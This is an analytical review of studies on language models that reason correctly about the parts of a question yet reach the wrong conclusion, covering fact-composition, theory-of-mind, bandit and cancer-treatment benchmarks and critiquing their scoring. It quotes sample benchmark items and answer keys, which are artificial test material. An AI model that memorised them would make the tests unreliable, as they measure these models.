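The wording of the sub-questions may explain part of AgentCoMa's larger gap. Asking which items are electrical makes the need to choose explicit, whereas in the full question the model has to infer it from text that also contains a list of numbers. Alazraki and colleagues tested a related possibility by adding the numbers to the commonsense question. Most models did worse, but the drop was much smaller than on the full question.

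Their explanation is that these mixed questions are rare in training data, so models treat them as pure arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons most relevant to the full question overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic question and by only 3% with those for the commonsense question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method finds neurons that contribute to the correct answer, and the full question has the same answer as the arithmetic question and nearly the same text. A large overlap would be likely even in a model that reasoned perfectly.

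### Two gates before the conclusion counts

A correct sub-answer may be a lucky guess, which can produce false conclusion errors. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, try to exclude such cases with two gates. Their test has 390 questions about the order of historical events, built from 79 facts such as the year of the telephone's invention. A question counts only if the model meets both requirements:

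1. It answers every fact correctly in all of several paraphrases.
2. It answers every sub-question correctly when asked separately.

They then measure how often the model gets the remaining full questions wrong. The first gate removes 15% to 44% of the questions that would pass the second gate alone. Without it, the overall failure rates would be 2.5 to 9.8 points higher.

Yu and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing three models with similar factual knowledge, with 88% to 90% of their answers stable. Qwen3-8B failed on 0% of the questions that need two facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12% and DeepHermes-3-8B on 47%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Qwen3 was trained with rewards for correct final answers, while DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning.

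The percentages stand for 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 questions. A 95% confidence interval for DeepHermes runs from about 24% to 71%, and the true rate for Qwen3 could be as high as 20%. The difference between these two models is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

These questions also have only two sensible answers, because they ask for the order of two events more than 50 years apart. Random guessing would fail half of them, so DeepHermes did about as well as chance. It may have been unable to compare dates that it knew, or it may have declined to answer some questions. The prompt told models to answer "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if they were genuinely uncertain, and the scoring counted that as wrong. A model that declined nine questions and answered the other ten correctly would fail the same 47%.

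A model may decline to answer often, depending on the prompt. Of 122 questions that passed the gates, Qwen2.5 declined 3.3% when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning, 25.4% when it asked only for an answer, and 45.9% when it was plain text with no required format.

The same paper's other question sets give different results for the three models. Each figure in this table is the share of full answers that were wrong after the gates were applied.

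| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact questions in the main test | 0% of 17 | 12% of 25 | 47% of 19 |
| Short questions on widely known facts | 0% of 360 | 11% of 360 | 16% of 360 |
| Science and history | 21% of 100 | 27% of 98 | 24% of 88 |
| Harder short questions | 3% | 50% | 40% |

Qwen3 has the lowest rate in every row, which supports the claim that it combines facts more reliably. The order of the other two models changes from row to row, and all three are close on science and history. The 47-point spread is therefore a poor summary of how much the models differ.

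### Scoring faults in the two-gate test

The answer key and the automatic grader add further errors. In one example that Yu and colleagues print as a failure, the question is what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model answered Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct because it took place in 1961, but the key accepts only the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another key wrongly places the French Revolution between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War. Both examples come from the smaller question sets. In the main test, the sample question about events between 1918 and 1969 has two options that fit, the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis, although only one should.

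The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. One of the researchers checked 225 of its decisions and found that it had accepted only 57% of the answers the researcher considered correct. The rate was 24% for Qwen2.5's answers and 72% for DeepHermes's, so Gemini may have graded the models unequally. These rates are lower than they would be on ordinary answers because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases.

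One supporting result should be set aside because its reported figures contradict each other. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 all the facts in the prompt and report that it still failed 88.9% of the questions that passed the sub-question gate. But for one group of 33 questions about locations, they report both 97% accuracy on the full questions, which allows only one wrong answer, and 11 wrong answers among the 12 questions that passed the gate.

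### Longer chains, written reasoning and training

Failure rates rose with the number of facts a question needed. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of the gated questions that needed four facts and 81% of those that needed eight. Failure rates also varied with the type of question. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 13 of 14 questions that asked it to rank events, but only 5 of 13 that asked which event came after another. Some of this difference comes from the answer format, because a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four events correctly and a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right option from four.

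Longer written reasoning removed most of the failures. The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences. When Qwen3 could write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, it corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures, and its failure rate stayed between 19% and 29% for four to eight facts. These models could usually combine the facts when allowed to reason at length, so a test that limits written reasoning partly measures the effect of that limit.

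Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with rewards for correct answers. The table shows the failure rates after training on questions of different lengths.

| Training questions | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Two and four facts | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Two, four and six facts, longer training | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Two, four, six and eight facts, longer training | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

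Training improved scores greatly on questions of the lengths it covered and much less at other lengths. The paper concludes that the skill transfers only weakly to longer questions. But the training sets had 120, 210 and 300 questions, the same numbers as the benchmark has at those lengths, and the paper describes no separate test questions. If the models trained on the test questions, the large improvements may be partly due to memorised answers. In that case, the improvement of 7 to 19 points at untrained lengths is a better measure of what the models learned.

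### What gating costs

Each gate makes a wrong conclusion easier to interpret, but it also changes which questions the tester is looking at.

Few multi-step questions remain after removing those with any part the model cannot answer. If a model has an independent 88% chance of knowing each fact, it knows both facts in 77% of two-fact questions but all eight in only 36% of eight-fact questions. Even fewer questions remained in practice. Of the 120 longest questions, Qwen2.5 could answer every part of 37, and Qwen3 could do so for 11. Three models that had only initial training had fewer than five remaining questions at every length, so the test could not measure how they combine facts.

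The questions that pass the gates are also easier, because they involve the facts the model knows best. Famous events are more likely to appear together in the training text, so the model may have read the answer to the full question. As a result, the failure rate on these questions may be lower than on less familiar material, and a tester should not apply it to the questions that the gates removed.

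Finally, the selection of questions changes with the model and the prompt. When Yu and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to think step by step, its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 39%. But the share of stable facts also fell, from 90% to 80%, and the number of questions that were selected dropped from 53 to 28. Because the two failure rates are for different sets of questions, some of the improvement may come from losing hard ones. The Qwen3 result is easier to interpret because it is a count of the particular failures that longer reasoning corrected.

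A tester can reduce this problem by choosing facts that all the models know. Yu and colleagues did this for the set of 360 short questions, using 113 facts that were stable for Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Every model then answered the same questions, and the sample was large enough to measure differences of a few points. The drawback is that the weakest model limits which facts can be used, and the resulting questions were so easy that Qwen3 made no mistakes.

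### Whether the model uses the intermediate fact

A model that passes both gates can supply the intermediate fact, but it may not use that fact to answer the full question. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate fact inside the model. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and the logit lens translates the state at each layer into the words it most resembles. If Llama 3 (3B) finds the Spanish for the opposite of a word in two steps, the English opposite should appear at an earlier layer than the Spanish word.

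When asked for the birth year of a film's director, the model often reached the correct year without any visible trace of the director's name in its internal processing. Across the examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong in 82% of cases. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the strong-signal pattern compositional processing and the weak-signal pattern direct processing. Direct processing was more common where a single fixed shift between the model's internal representations of words could take it from the input to the final answer.

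The pattern was only weakly related to accuracy, so the direct route is not simply faulty. But the direct route makes response patterns harder to interpret. A model that recalls the year directly can get the full question right without knowing the director, which a tester might mistake for a lucky guess. A model can also know both facts separately and still get the full question wrong because direct recall failed. The logit lens does not detect everything a model represents, so a missing trace does not prove that the model skipped the step.

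When a model does reason in two steps, the second step seems to be the weaker one. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) summarises research in which lower layers find the intermediate fact and upper layers use it to look up the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites findings that the upper layers often fail to use the fact even when the lower layers have found it. One proposed reason is that the model starts the second step too late, when few layers remain. Writing the intermediate fact down would avoid this, because the model could then read it as input and start the second step from the first layer.

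A wrong answer sometimes shows at which step the model stopped. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models could answer nearly all the separate parts but only 11 or 12 of the full questions in the first phrasing. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country would answer "Denmark", giving the intermediate fact as the final answer.

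### Results from 2026 with the reasoning visible

In the studies above, the tester usually asked for the parts in separate prompts. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) instead examined the reasoning within a single reply. They gave Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B questions with all the evidence needed to answer them, and people judged each step of the 2,598 replies.

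In 69 replies, every step was sound and the reasoning reached the correct answer, but the model submitted a different one. One question was which of two films has the director who was born first. Qwen3-8B wrote that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first, but answered *Please Give*.

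These are conclusion errors in the strict sense, since the replies contain the correct intermediate answers. They are also rare. In another 1,914 replies, the reasoning was sound and supported the submitted answer, so the model departed from its own correct reasoning in about 3.5% of replies with sound reasoning. The much larger gaps in other studies therefore probably include many failures before the last step, such as not looking up the intermediate fact.

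None of these studies reports a paired gap for the strongest models of 2026. *Think Fast* (2026) comes closest, testing frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, without written reasoning. It finds that the best of them can reliably follow chains of five or six steps. These chains are much longer than two-step questions, but the paper measures overall performance by chain length, and a paired gap would also require the models' answers to the separate steps.

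## Beliefs identified correctly, behaviour predicted wrongly

A short story can test whether a model applies a fact it has recognised. The reader learns something that one character does not know, and the model has to predict what that character will do. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. In the classic test for children, Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

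Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, turned such stories into probes with three parts. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each question has two options:

- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay)
- Judgment: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes)

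The second and third answers depend on the first. Mary cannot see the mould inside the can, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. A model makes a conclusion error if it answers that Mary is unaware of the mould but predicts that she will report it.

### Stories in which nobody knows

Gu and colleagues started from ten everyday situations that keep a fact hidden from someone, such as faults in second-hand goods or the contents of a closed bag. Four language models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories, each with one action that fits a character who is unaware of the fact and another that fits a character who knows it. The stories avoid words such as "notices" and "believes", which could give away the answer. Three people checked each story, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three accepted.

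Every main character is unaware of the hidden fact, because if Mary knew about the mould, a correct prediction would not show whether the model had used her knowledge or only the state of the chips. But this design also means that the correct answer to the mental-state question is always "no" and the correct judgment is always "reasonable". A model that always answers "no" scores 100% on the mental-state question without understanding any story. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on that question and the larger Llama-3.2-3B only 62.1%, so a high score may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no".

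The paper first appeared in October 2024. A later version covers 21 models, the newest of which is GPT-5 from August 2025. These are six of the results:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
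| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

The last three models in the table reason before they answer and have the highest judgment scores. But reasoning does not guarantee good behaviour prediction. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on behaviour prediction, and o1, the successor to o1-preview, scored only 58.8%. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories did about equally well on all three types of question.

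In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly said that the neighbour did not know about the snake. But it predicted that he would keep a safe distance and alert animal control, when the correct answer was that he would offer to help carry the toolbox. When told to think step by step, it reasoned about the danger of a snake bite and made the same prediction.

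The wording of the judgment question may explain some of the low scores. The full prompt says that the character took one action "and not" the other, which could suggest that Mary knew enough to report the mould. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three models, all of which still mentioned both actions, and no score exceeded 30%. The wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people did much better on the question.

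The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-8B got only the judgment right in 33% of stories and only the behaviour right in 17%. Given its accuracies of 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment, it must have got both right in about 21.5%, close to the 21.0% expected if the two were independent. Whether its judgment was right therefore had almost nothing to do with whether it had predicted the behaviour correctly. Its judgment accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

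### Scores below chance

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) used the same stories in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. They call the mental-state question explicit and the questions about behaviour and judgement applied. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state in 99.4% of stories, predicted the behaviour correctly in 28.9% and judged it correctly in 26.2%. None of these scores is close to what guessing would produce, but their average of 51.5% looks like the score of a model that guesses throughout.

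Random guessing on 1,147 two-option questions would almost always score between 45% and 55%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.9%, so it must have been following some rule that usually gives the wrong answer. One rule that fits is that characters act on everything stated in the story. Under this rule, Mary would report the mould, and it would be unreasonable for her to pay.

The scoring method may have contributed to this result, but it is unlikely to explain it alone. Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option and counted the more probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. The wrong action often repeats a word from the story, such as "moldy", which could make it more probable. But when Gu and colleagues had the same model reply with the letter of an option, it still scored only 38.5% on behaviour.

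The two studies disagree more about other scores:

| Model and study | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |

Qwen's judgment score differs by 51 points between the two methods on the same stories. The mental-state score is the highest in every row, so that part of the finding holds under both methods, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the tester asks and scores the questions.

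### When separate accuracies are enough

Saxena and colleagues measure the gap by subtraction, which ignores how the answers are paired. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limits on the joint score from the section on scoring make up for this. The model cannot have got both the mental state and the behaviour right in more than 28.9% of stories, or in less than 99.4% + 28.9% − 100% = 28.3%. Dividing both limits by 99.4% gives its accuracy on behaviour when it had identified the mental state correctly:

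28.5% ≤ conditional conclusion accuracy ≤ 29.1%

The range is narrow because the model got the mental state wrong in only about seven stories. It predicted the wrong behaviour in about 71% of the others, regardless of what it predicted in those seven.

The same calculation gives only a wide range for Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 83.4% on mental states and 50.7% on behaviour, so its conditional accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 61%. Only the paired answers could show whether that accuracy is better or worse than guessing.

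The limits are also close together when accuracy on the conclusion is near 0% or 100%. A third model, GPT-oss-20B, predicted 69.6% of behaviours correctly but got only 3.1% of judgments right. Even if all its correct judgments were about stories where it also predicted the behaviour correctly, its judgment accuracy on those stories would be only 4.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 28.9% and 26.2% on the same two questions, that accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 91%.

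An accuracy near 0% on the earlier part does not help in this way. It forces the joint score close to zero, but the few probes where the model answers the earlier part correctly could have any mixture of right and wrong conclusions.

### Reminding the model what the character knows

Saxena and colleagues tried several ways to improve the applied answers. The reminder, which Gu and colleagues had introduced, puts the mental-state question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt before the next question. Another method shows the model a different story of the same kind, with a behaviour question and its correct answer. A third uses that answered example to adjust a small set of added weights, which the researchers reset before the next story. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

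| Help | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Answered example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Brief training on the example | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% | 33.7% |

The reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour by 34 points to 63.2%, but a model could gain 21 of those points by dropping its wrong rule and guessing. The model now does better than chance but is still wrong in 37% of stories. These failures are stronger evidence of conclusion errors than the original 71% failure rate, which came from questions asked in separate prompts.

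The answered example helped slightly more with behaviour, but it may have taught the model a shortcut. The correct action is always the one that ignores the hidden problem, and a single example is enough to suggest that pattern. A model could then choose "pay for the chips" without considering what Mary knows. The shortcut would not help with judgment, and Llama-3.1-8B's judgment accuracy fell by almost half. A model that had learned to consider what the character knows would probably have improved on both questions.

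Results for the other two models were mixed. When given an answered example, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.7% to 60.5% on behaviour but fell from 74.0% to 45.4% on judgment. GPT-oss-20B improved on both, from 69.6% to 73.4% on behaviour and from 3.1% to 26.8% on judgment. When the example came from a different kind of situation, its judgment score reached 42.2%, still below chance. Saxena and colleagues note that this comparison cannot rule out that the example simply made one kind of answer more attractive.

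Larger models benefited more from reminders. Gu and colleagues report that a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and from 15.3% to 42.2%. They also compared two instructions for written reasoning:

| Help given to GPT-4o | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% | 39.2% |
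| The same, plus think about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| The longer instruction and the reminder | 93.5% | 94.7% |

GPT-4o could therefore answer nearly all the questions when the prompt specified what to consider. Without that help, it scored low largely because it did not consider what the character knew.

### What recovery shows about ability

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because a model lacks some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or because it has the ability but doesn't use it reliably when asked in the ordinary way. Recovery after a reminder supports the second explanation, because it shows that the model can do more than it does in the ordinary test.

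To predict Mary's behaviour, a model has to realise that her knowledge matters, but the reminder already points this out. A high score with the reminder therefore shows that the model can infer the action from the belief, but not that it would consider the belief unprompted. An assistant that had to warn Mary about the chips would need to do both. A high score with answered examples is even weaker evidence, because the examples can give the model a pattern it did not have before.

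A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Hi-ToM tests nested beliefs, such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is. Brief training on answered questions left Qwen2.5-7B's score at 40.7%, but putting such questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 60.6%. A tester who tried only the training might have concluded that the model could do no better.

The gap is also much smaller, or reversed, on some other tests. On OpenToM, which asks about characters' attitudes and then about more complicated beliefs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.2 points higher on the explicit questions than on the applied ones. On DynToM, which follows two characters through five scenes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions. These comparisons are less direct than SimpleToM's, because the explicit and applied questions are not matched to the same fact.

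### One belief in several formats

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, take a different approach. Their benchmark, FANToM, tests whether a model gives consistent answers to several questions that require the same piece of reasoning. It contains 256 conversations in which people leave and return. In one of them, Kailey goes to get coffee while the others discuss Linda's golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and answers questions in six formats:

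- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (free answer)
- Does Kailey believe that it is a golden retriever, or does she not know? (two options)
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? (list)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (list)
- Does David know the correct answer? (yes or no, for each person)
- Does Sally know this information? (yes or no, for each person)

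All six question formats in FANToM depend on who heard the conversation about the dog. The joint score covers all six, but Kim and colleagues leave out the free-form answers when they compare models with people. In SimpleToM, a wrong behaviour prediction after a correct mental-state answer suggests that the model failed at the step from mental state to behaviour. A mixed result in FANToM shows mainly that the model's success depends on the question format.

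The GPT-4 version available in June 2023 scored 85.9 and 90.3 out of 100 on the two yes-or-no formats when it answered directly. Even with step-by-step reasoning, it got all the formats right in only 26.6% of sets. By October, GPT-4's score on this measure had fallen to 14.8%. Llama-2 70B scored 0.4%, and people scored 87.5%. Kim and colleagues trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, on part of the benchmark. It did about as well as people on single formats but got all the formats right in only 53.7% of sets.

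Much of this drop could come from the length of the sets. The benchmark's totals imply about 12 answers per set, even excluding free-form answers. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 12 would be right in only 28% of sets. This calculation is rough because GPT-4's accuracy varied between formats, but a joint score near 27% does not by itself show unusual inconsistency.

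The human score is also easier to achieve. People answered only the two-option and list questions, about four per set, because the researchers considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for them. Eleven students completed 32 sets and got 28 right (87.5%). With so few sets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 95%. That is still far above GPT-4's score, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

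### Ambiguous answers in FANToM

Some of the answers in the key are debatable. In one sample conversation, Anna says while Gina is away that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. The question is how Gina believes Anna motivated herself during hard workouts. The answer in the key is that Anna listened to upbeat songs, but Gina could reasonably have no view, because she did not hear Anna talk about those workouts.

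The list question for the same conversation asks who knows the correct answer, and the answer key lists only Sabrina and Anna. A model might include Gina because she has heard about one thing that motivates Anna. Under the joint score, the model would then fail the whole set because of that one disagreement with the key. Crowdworkers checked the answers to the two-option questions, and the researchers removed about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous. The paper describes no such check for the list questions.

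Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the main pattern of mistakes, which resembles the one in SimpleToM. When listing who knew something, models more often included people who had missed the conversation than left out people who had heard it. On questions about what one character believes, OpenAI's davinci-003 was right only 15.4% of the time, although the scoring compares just two possible answers. Like Llama-3.1-8B, it usually answered as if the character knew what the reader knew.

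These models all date from 2023 or earlier. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) studied newer models that reason before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models psychological tests and wrote new variants of simple stories, because the models might have seen the published ones in training. They also analysed benchmark results from an earlier paper. The reasoning models were more robust to changes in the prompts and stories. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, and see little sign of a new kind of social reasoning. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off, so their comparisons are not fully controlled.

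## Values computed correctly, another option chosen

A story like the one about the mouldy chips leaves the model to work out what matters. In other decision problems, the tester can tell the model to calculate a value for each option and choose the option with the highest value. A model that then chooses a different option has contradicted its own figures. Researchers call this mismatch between what a model works out and what it does the knowing-doing gap.

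### A rule for choosing between buttons

The main test of this gap uses a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the player chooses among several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player does not know. The player presses one button per step and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The button with the best average so far is a safe choice, but one that the player has pressed only twice may be better than those two results suggest.

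The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus to each average:

value = average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of presses in the game so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed this particular button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The player presses the button with the highest value. This is a made-up example after 20 presses:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
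|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

Red has the best average, but the rule picks green because two presses are too few to estimate green's average reward well. An unpressed button has an infinite value, so the rule picks every button once before repeating any.

The game works as a probe if the model writes down the values before it chooses. The values are the earlier parts, and the choice is the conclusion.

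### The buttons that Gemma did not press

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 27B play 64 games of 50 steps each. They prompted the model to write down the UCB rule, calculate each button's value and choose accordingly. They extracted the values from its written reasoning and compared them with the true ones.

The researchers judged the reasoning correct in 87% of steps. Gemma chose the button with the highest value in only 21% of those steps. In 58%, it chose the highest-valued button among those it had already pressed, which the researchers call a greedy choice.

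The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, and its appendix gives 89% for correct reasoning. The 58% figure may differ from the 64% because it is a share of all steps, since 58 is about 65% of 89, although the paper describes it as a share of the correct ones. If the 21% is also a share of all steps, Gemma's conditional conclusion accuracy would be about 24% rather than 21%, which is still low.

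The reasoning counts as correct if it gives the highest value to the correct button, even if the numbers are wrong. Schmied and colleagues chose this criterion because Gemma struggled with logarithms and square roots. In their example reply, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and had not pressed the others. It calculated a value of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, but the formula gives 1.58 and 1.62. The reasoning still counted as correct because Gemma also wrote that the other buttons had infinite values. It added that it would explore them later, then pressed green again.

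As in that example, a greedy mismatch can occur only while at least one button remains unpressed. Once a player has pressed every button, the highest value among the pressed buttons is the highest overall, and the scoring counts choosing it as optimal. In the steps where a mismatch can occur, the model can identify the highest value without arithmetic, just by noticing which buttons it has not tried.

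The 58% shows that Gemma kept pressing familiar buttons after writing that the untried ones had the highest value, not that it carefully calculated values and then ignored them. This is still a conclusion error, because the correct values were in its reply and it was instructed to follow them. But the result is evidence of reluctance to explore, and only weak evidence about cases like the table above, where the model has to compare three finite numbers.

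The labels can also mislead. Suppose the table had a fourth button, yellow, which the player had never pressed. Yellow would be the optimal choice. Pressing green would count as greedy, although it has the worst average of the other three. Pressing red, which most people would call the greedy choice, would count as "other". If two buttons were untried, both would have infinite values, and the paper does not explain whether either choice would count as optimal.

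A single button that the model never presses can also produce many mismatches. If the model presses the other nine of the ten buttons in the first nine steps, all 41 remaining steps can count as greedy. The 3,200 steps are therefore far from independent, so a confidence interval should be computed by resampling whole games.

### Trying every button and training on rewards

Gemma also explored too little without the UCB instructions. In games with ten buttons, the 27B model pressed an average of 6.5 of them over 50 steps when it wrote out its reasoning, and about a quarter of them when it didn't.

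Schmied and colleagues tested whether models keep pressing one button because they copy the action that appears most often in the prompt. They repeated one action up to 100 times in the history. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, chose the repeated action 96% of the time, but the 27B model did so only 14% of the time, so copying explains little of the larger model's behaviour.

The most effective remedy was to make the model try every button once at the start of each game. With this change, the 27B model did almost as well as the UCB rule. The researchers conclude that the model can choose well when it has enough information but does not gather that information on its own. The remedy also makes greedy mismatches impossible under their definition, so it cannot show whether Gemma would follow the values it computed when the UCB rule favours a button with a poor average.

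They also trained the 2B and 9B models with rewards from the game. Both models' regret, the reward they lost compared with always pressing the best button, fell. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. With an extra reward for pressing a new button, that share rose from 50% to 70%.

According to the abstract, this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But the researchers report measuring the gap only in the original 27B model, not after training, so the evidence is indirect. Less regret and more exploration would be expected if the gap had narrowed, but a model could also achieve both without calculating any values.

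In another experiment, they trained the 2B model on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule. It came close to the rule's performance whether or not the training examples included the written calculations. A model that chooses the right button may therefore not have used the values that the rule requires, just as the values a model writes down may not have produced its choice.

### A smaller model with three buttons

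In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three buttons, again with 64 games of 50 steps. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PaperGuide-7B, a version they had trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers for an answer.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5-7B | PaperGuide-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged correct | 87% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Best button chosen when the reasoning was correct | 21% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
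| Both correct | 18% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Gemma has the lowest conditional conclusion accuracy but the highest joint score. The games also differ, since pressing at random hits the best of three buttons a third of the time. The usual adjustment for guessing lowers Qwen's score from 41.6% to 12% and PaperGuide's from 50.3% to 25%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a smaller knowing-doing gap. The two percentages are based on about 440 and 530 steps, or seven to eight per game. If those steps were independent, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. But a correlation of only 0.2 between steps of the same game would make chance a plausible explanation.

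The 13.7% is harder to explain. A model that named one of three buttons at random would be right about 33% of the time, so Qwen did worse than guessing at identifying the highest value. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Unreadable replies.** The prompt required the values in a strict format, and a program may have marked every reply that broke it as wrong. If Qwen's readable answers were no better than guesses, only about 41% of its replies would have been readable.
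- **Untried buttons.** Qwen may have given untried buttons a value of zero or left them out. It would then be wrong on every step until it had pressed all three, which might take the whole game.
- **An undefined bonus.** The prompt multiplied the bonus by a positive number c but did not say what c was. In the table of red, blue and green, c is √2 and green wins. With c = 0.1, red wins. A model could therefore calculate correctly and still disagree with the key.

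The first two could push the score well below a third. The description of the probe does not rule out either, because it omits how the researchers counted unreadable replies and which value of c they used for the key.

This uncertainty also affects the 41.6% figure. The gate removed about 86% of Qwen's steps, and the remaining ones may be unusual, for example because they come from the few games in which Qwen tried every button early. The result shows that Qwen often failed to act on correct values, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in general.

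### Correct next steps in cancer cases

Neither bandit study tested a frontier model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. Most of the questions came from treatment guidelines, and 419 came from published cases of colorectal cancer.

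A program compared each reply with the answer key. On 3.1% to 9.1% of the questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision was not fully correct. Zhang and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-action gap and describe these cases as failures to decide correctly rather than a lack of knowledge.

These percentages are shares of all questions, not just those where the reasoning mentioned the correct step. The error rate on those questions can't be calculated exactly without knowing how often the reasoning mentioned that step, but the published accuracies give a lower limit. Qwen 3.6-Plus, which had the largest gap, answered about 31% of all questions correctly. The rate is lowest if its reasoning mentioned the correct step every time it answered correctly. In that case, it mentioned the step in about 40 of every 100 questions and chose another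 in 9.1 of those 40, or 23%. The same calculation gives at least 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the smallest gap.

But mentioning a step is much weaker evidence than calculating the highest value. The researchers describe two common situations. In one, the guideline allows two or three treatments, and the model lists them all, including the correct one, but then asks for more information. In the other, the model identifies the biomarker that should decide the treatment but presents several treatments side by side. The model hasn't concluded in either case that the correct treatment is the best one.

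The first situation may not be an error. The paper describes questions with several permitted treatments in two incompatible ways. According to the methods section, the model must select the treatment that suits the patient, but the results section counts the same 920 questions among those where the model must request more information before it acts. If the second description is right, a model that lists the options and requests more information has done what the question requires.

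Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. This supports the program's grading of final answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. They did not separately check whether the reasoning had identified the correct step, which is the other part of the measurement.

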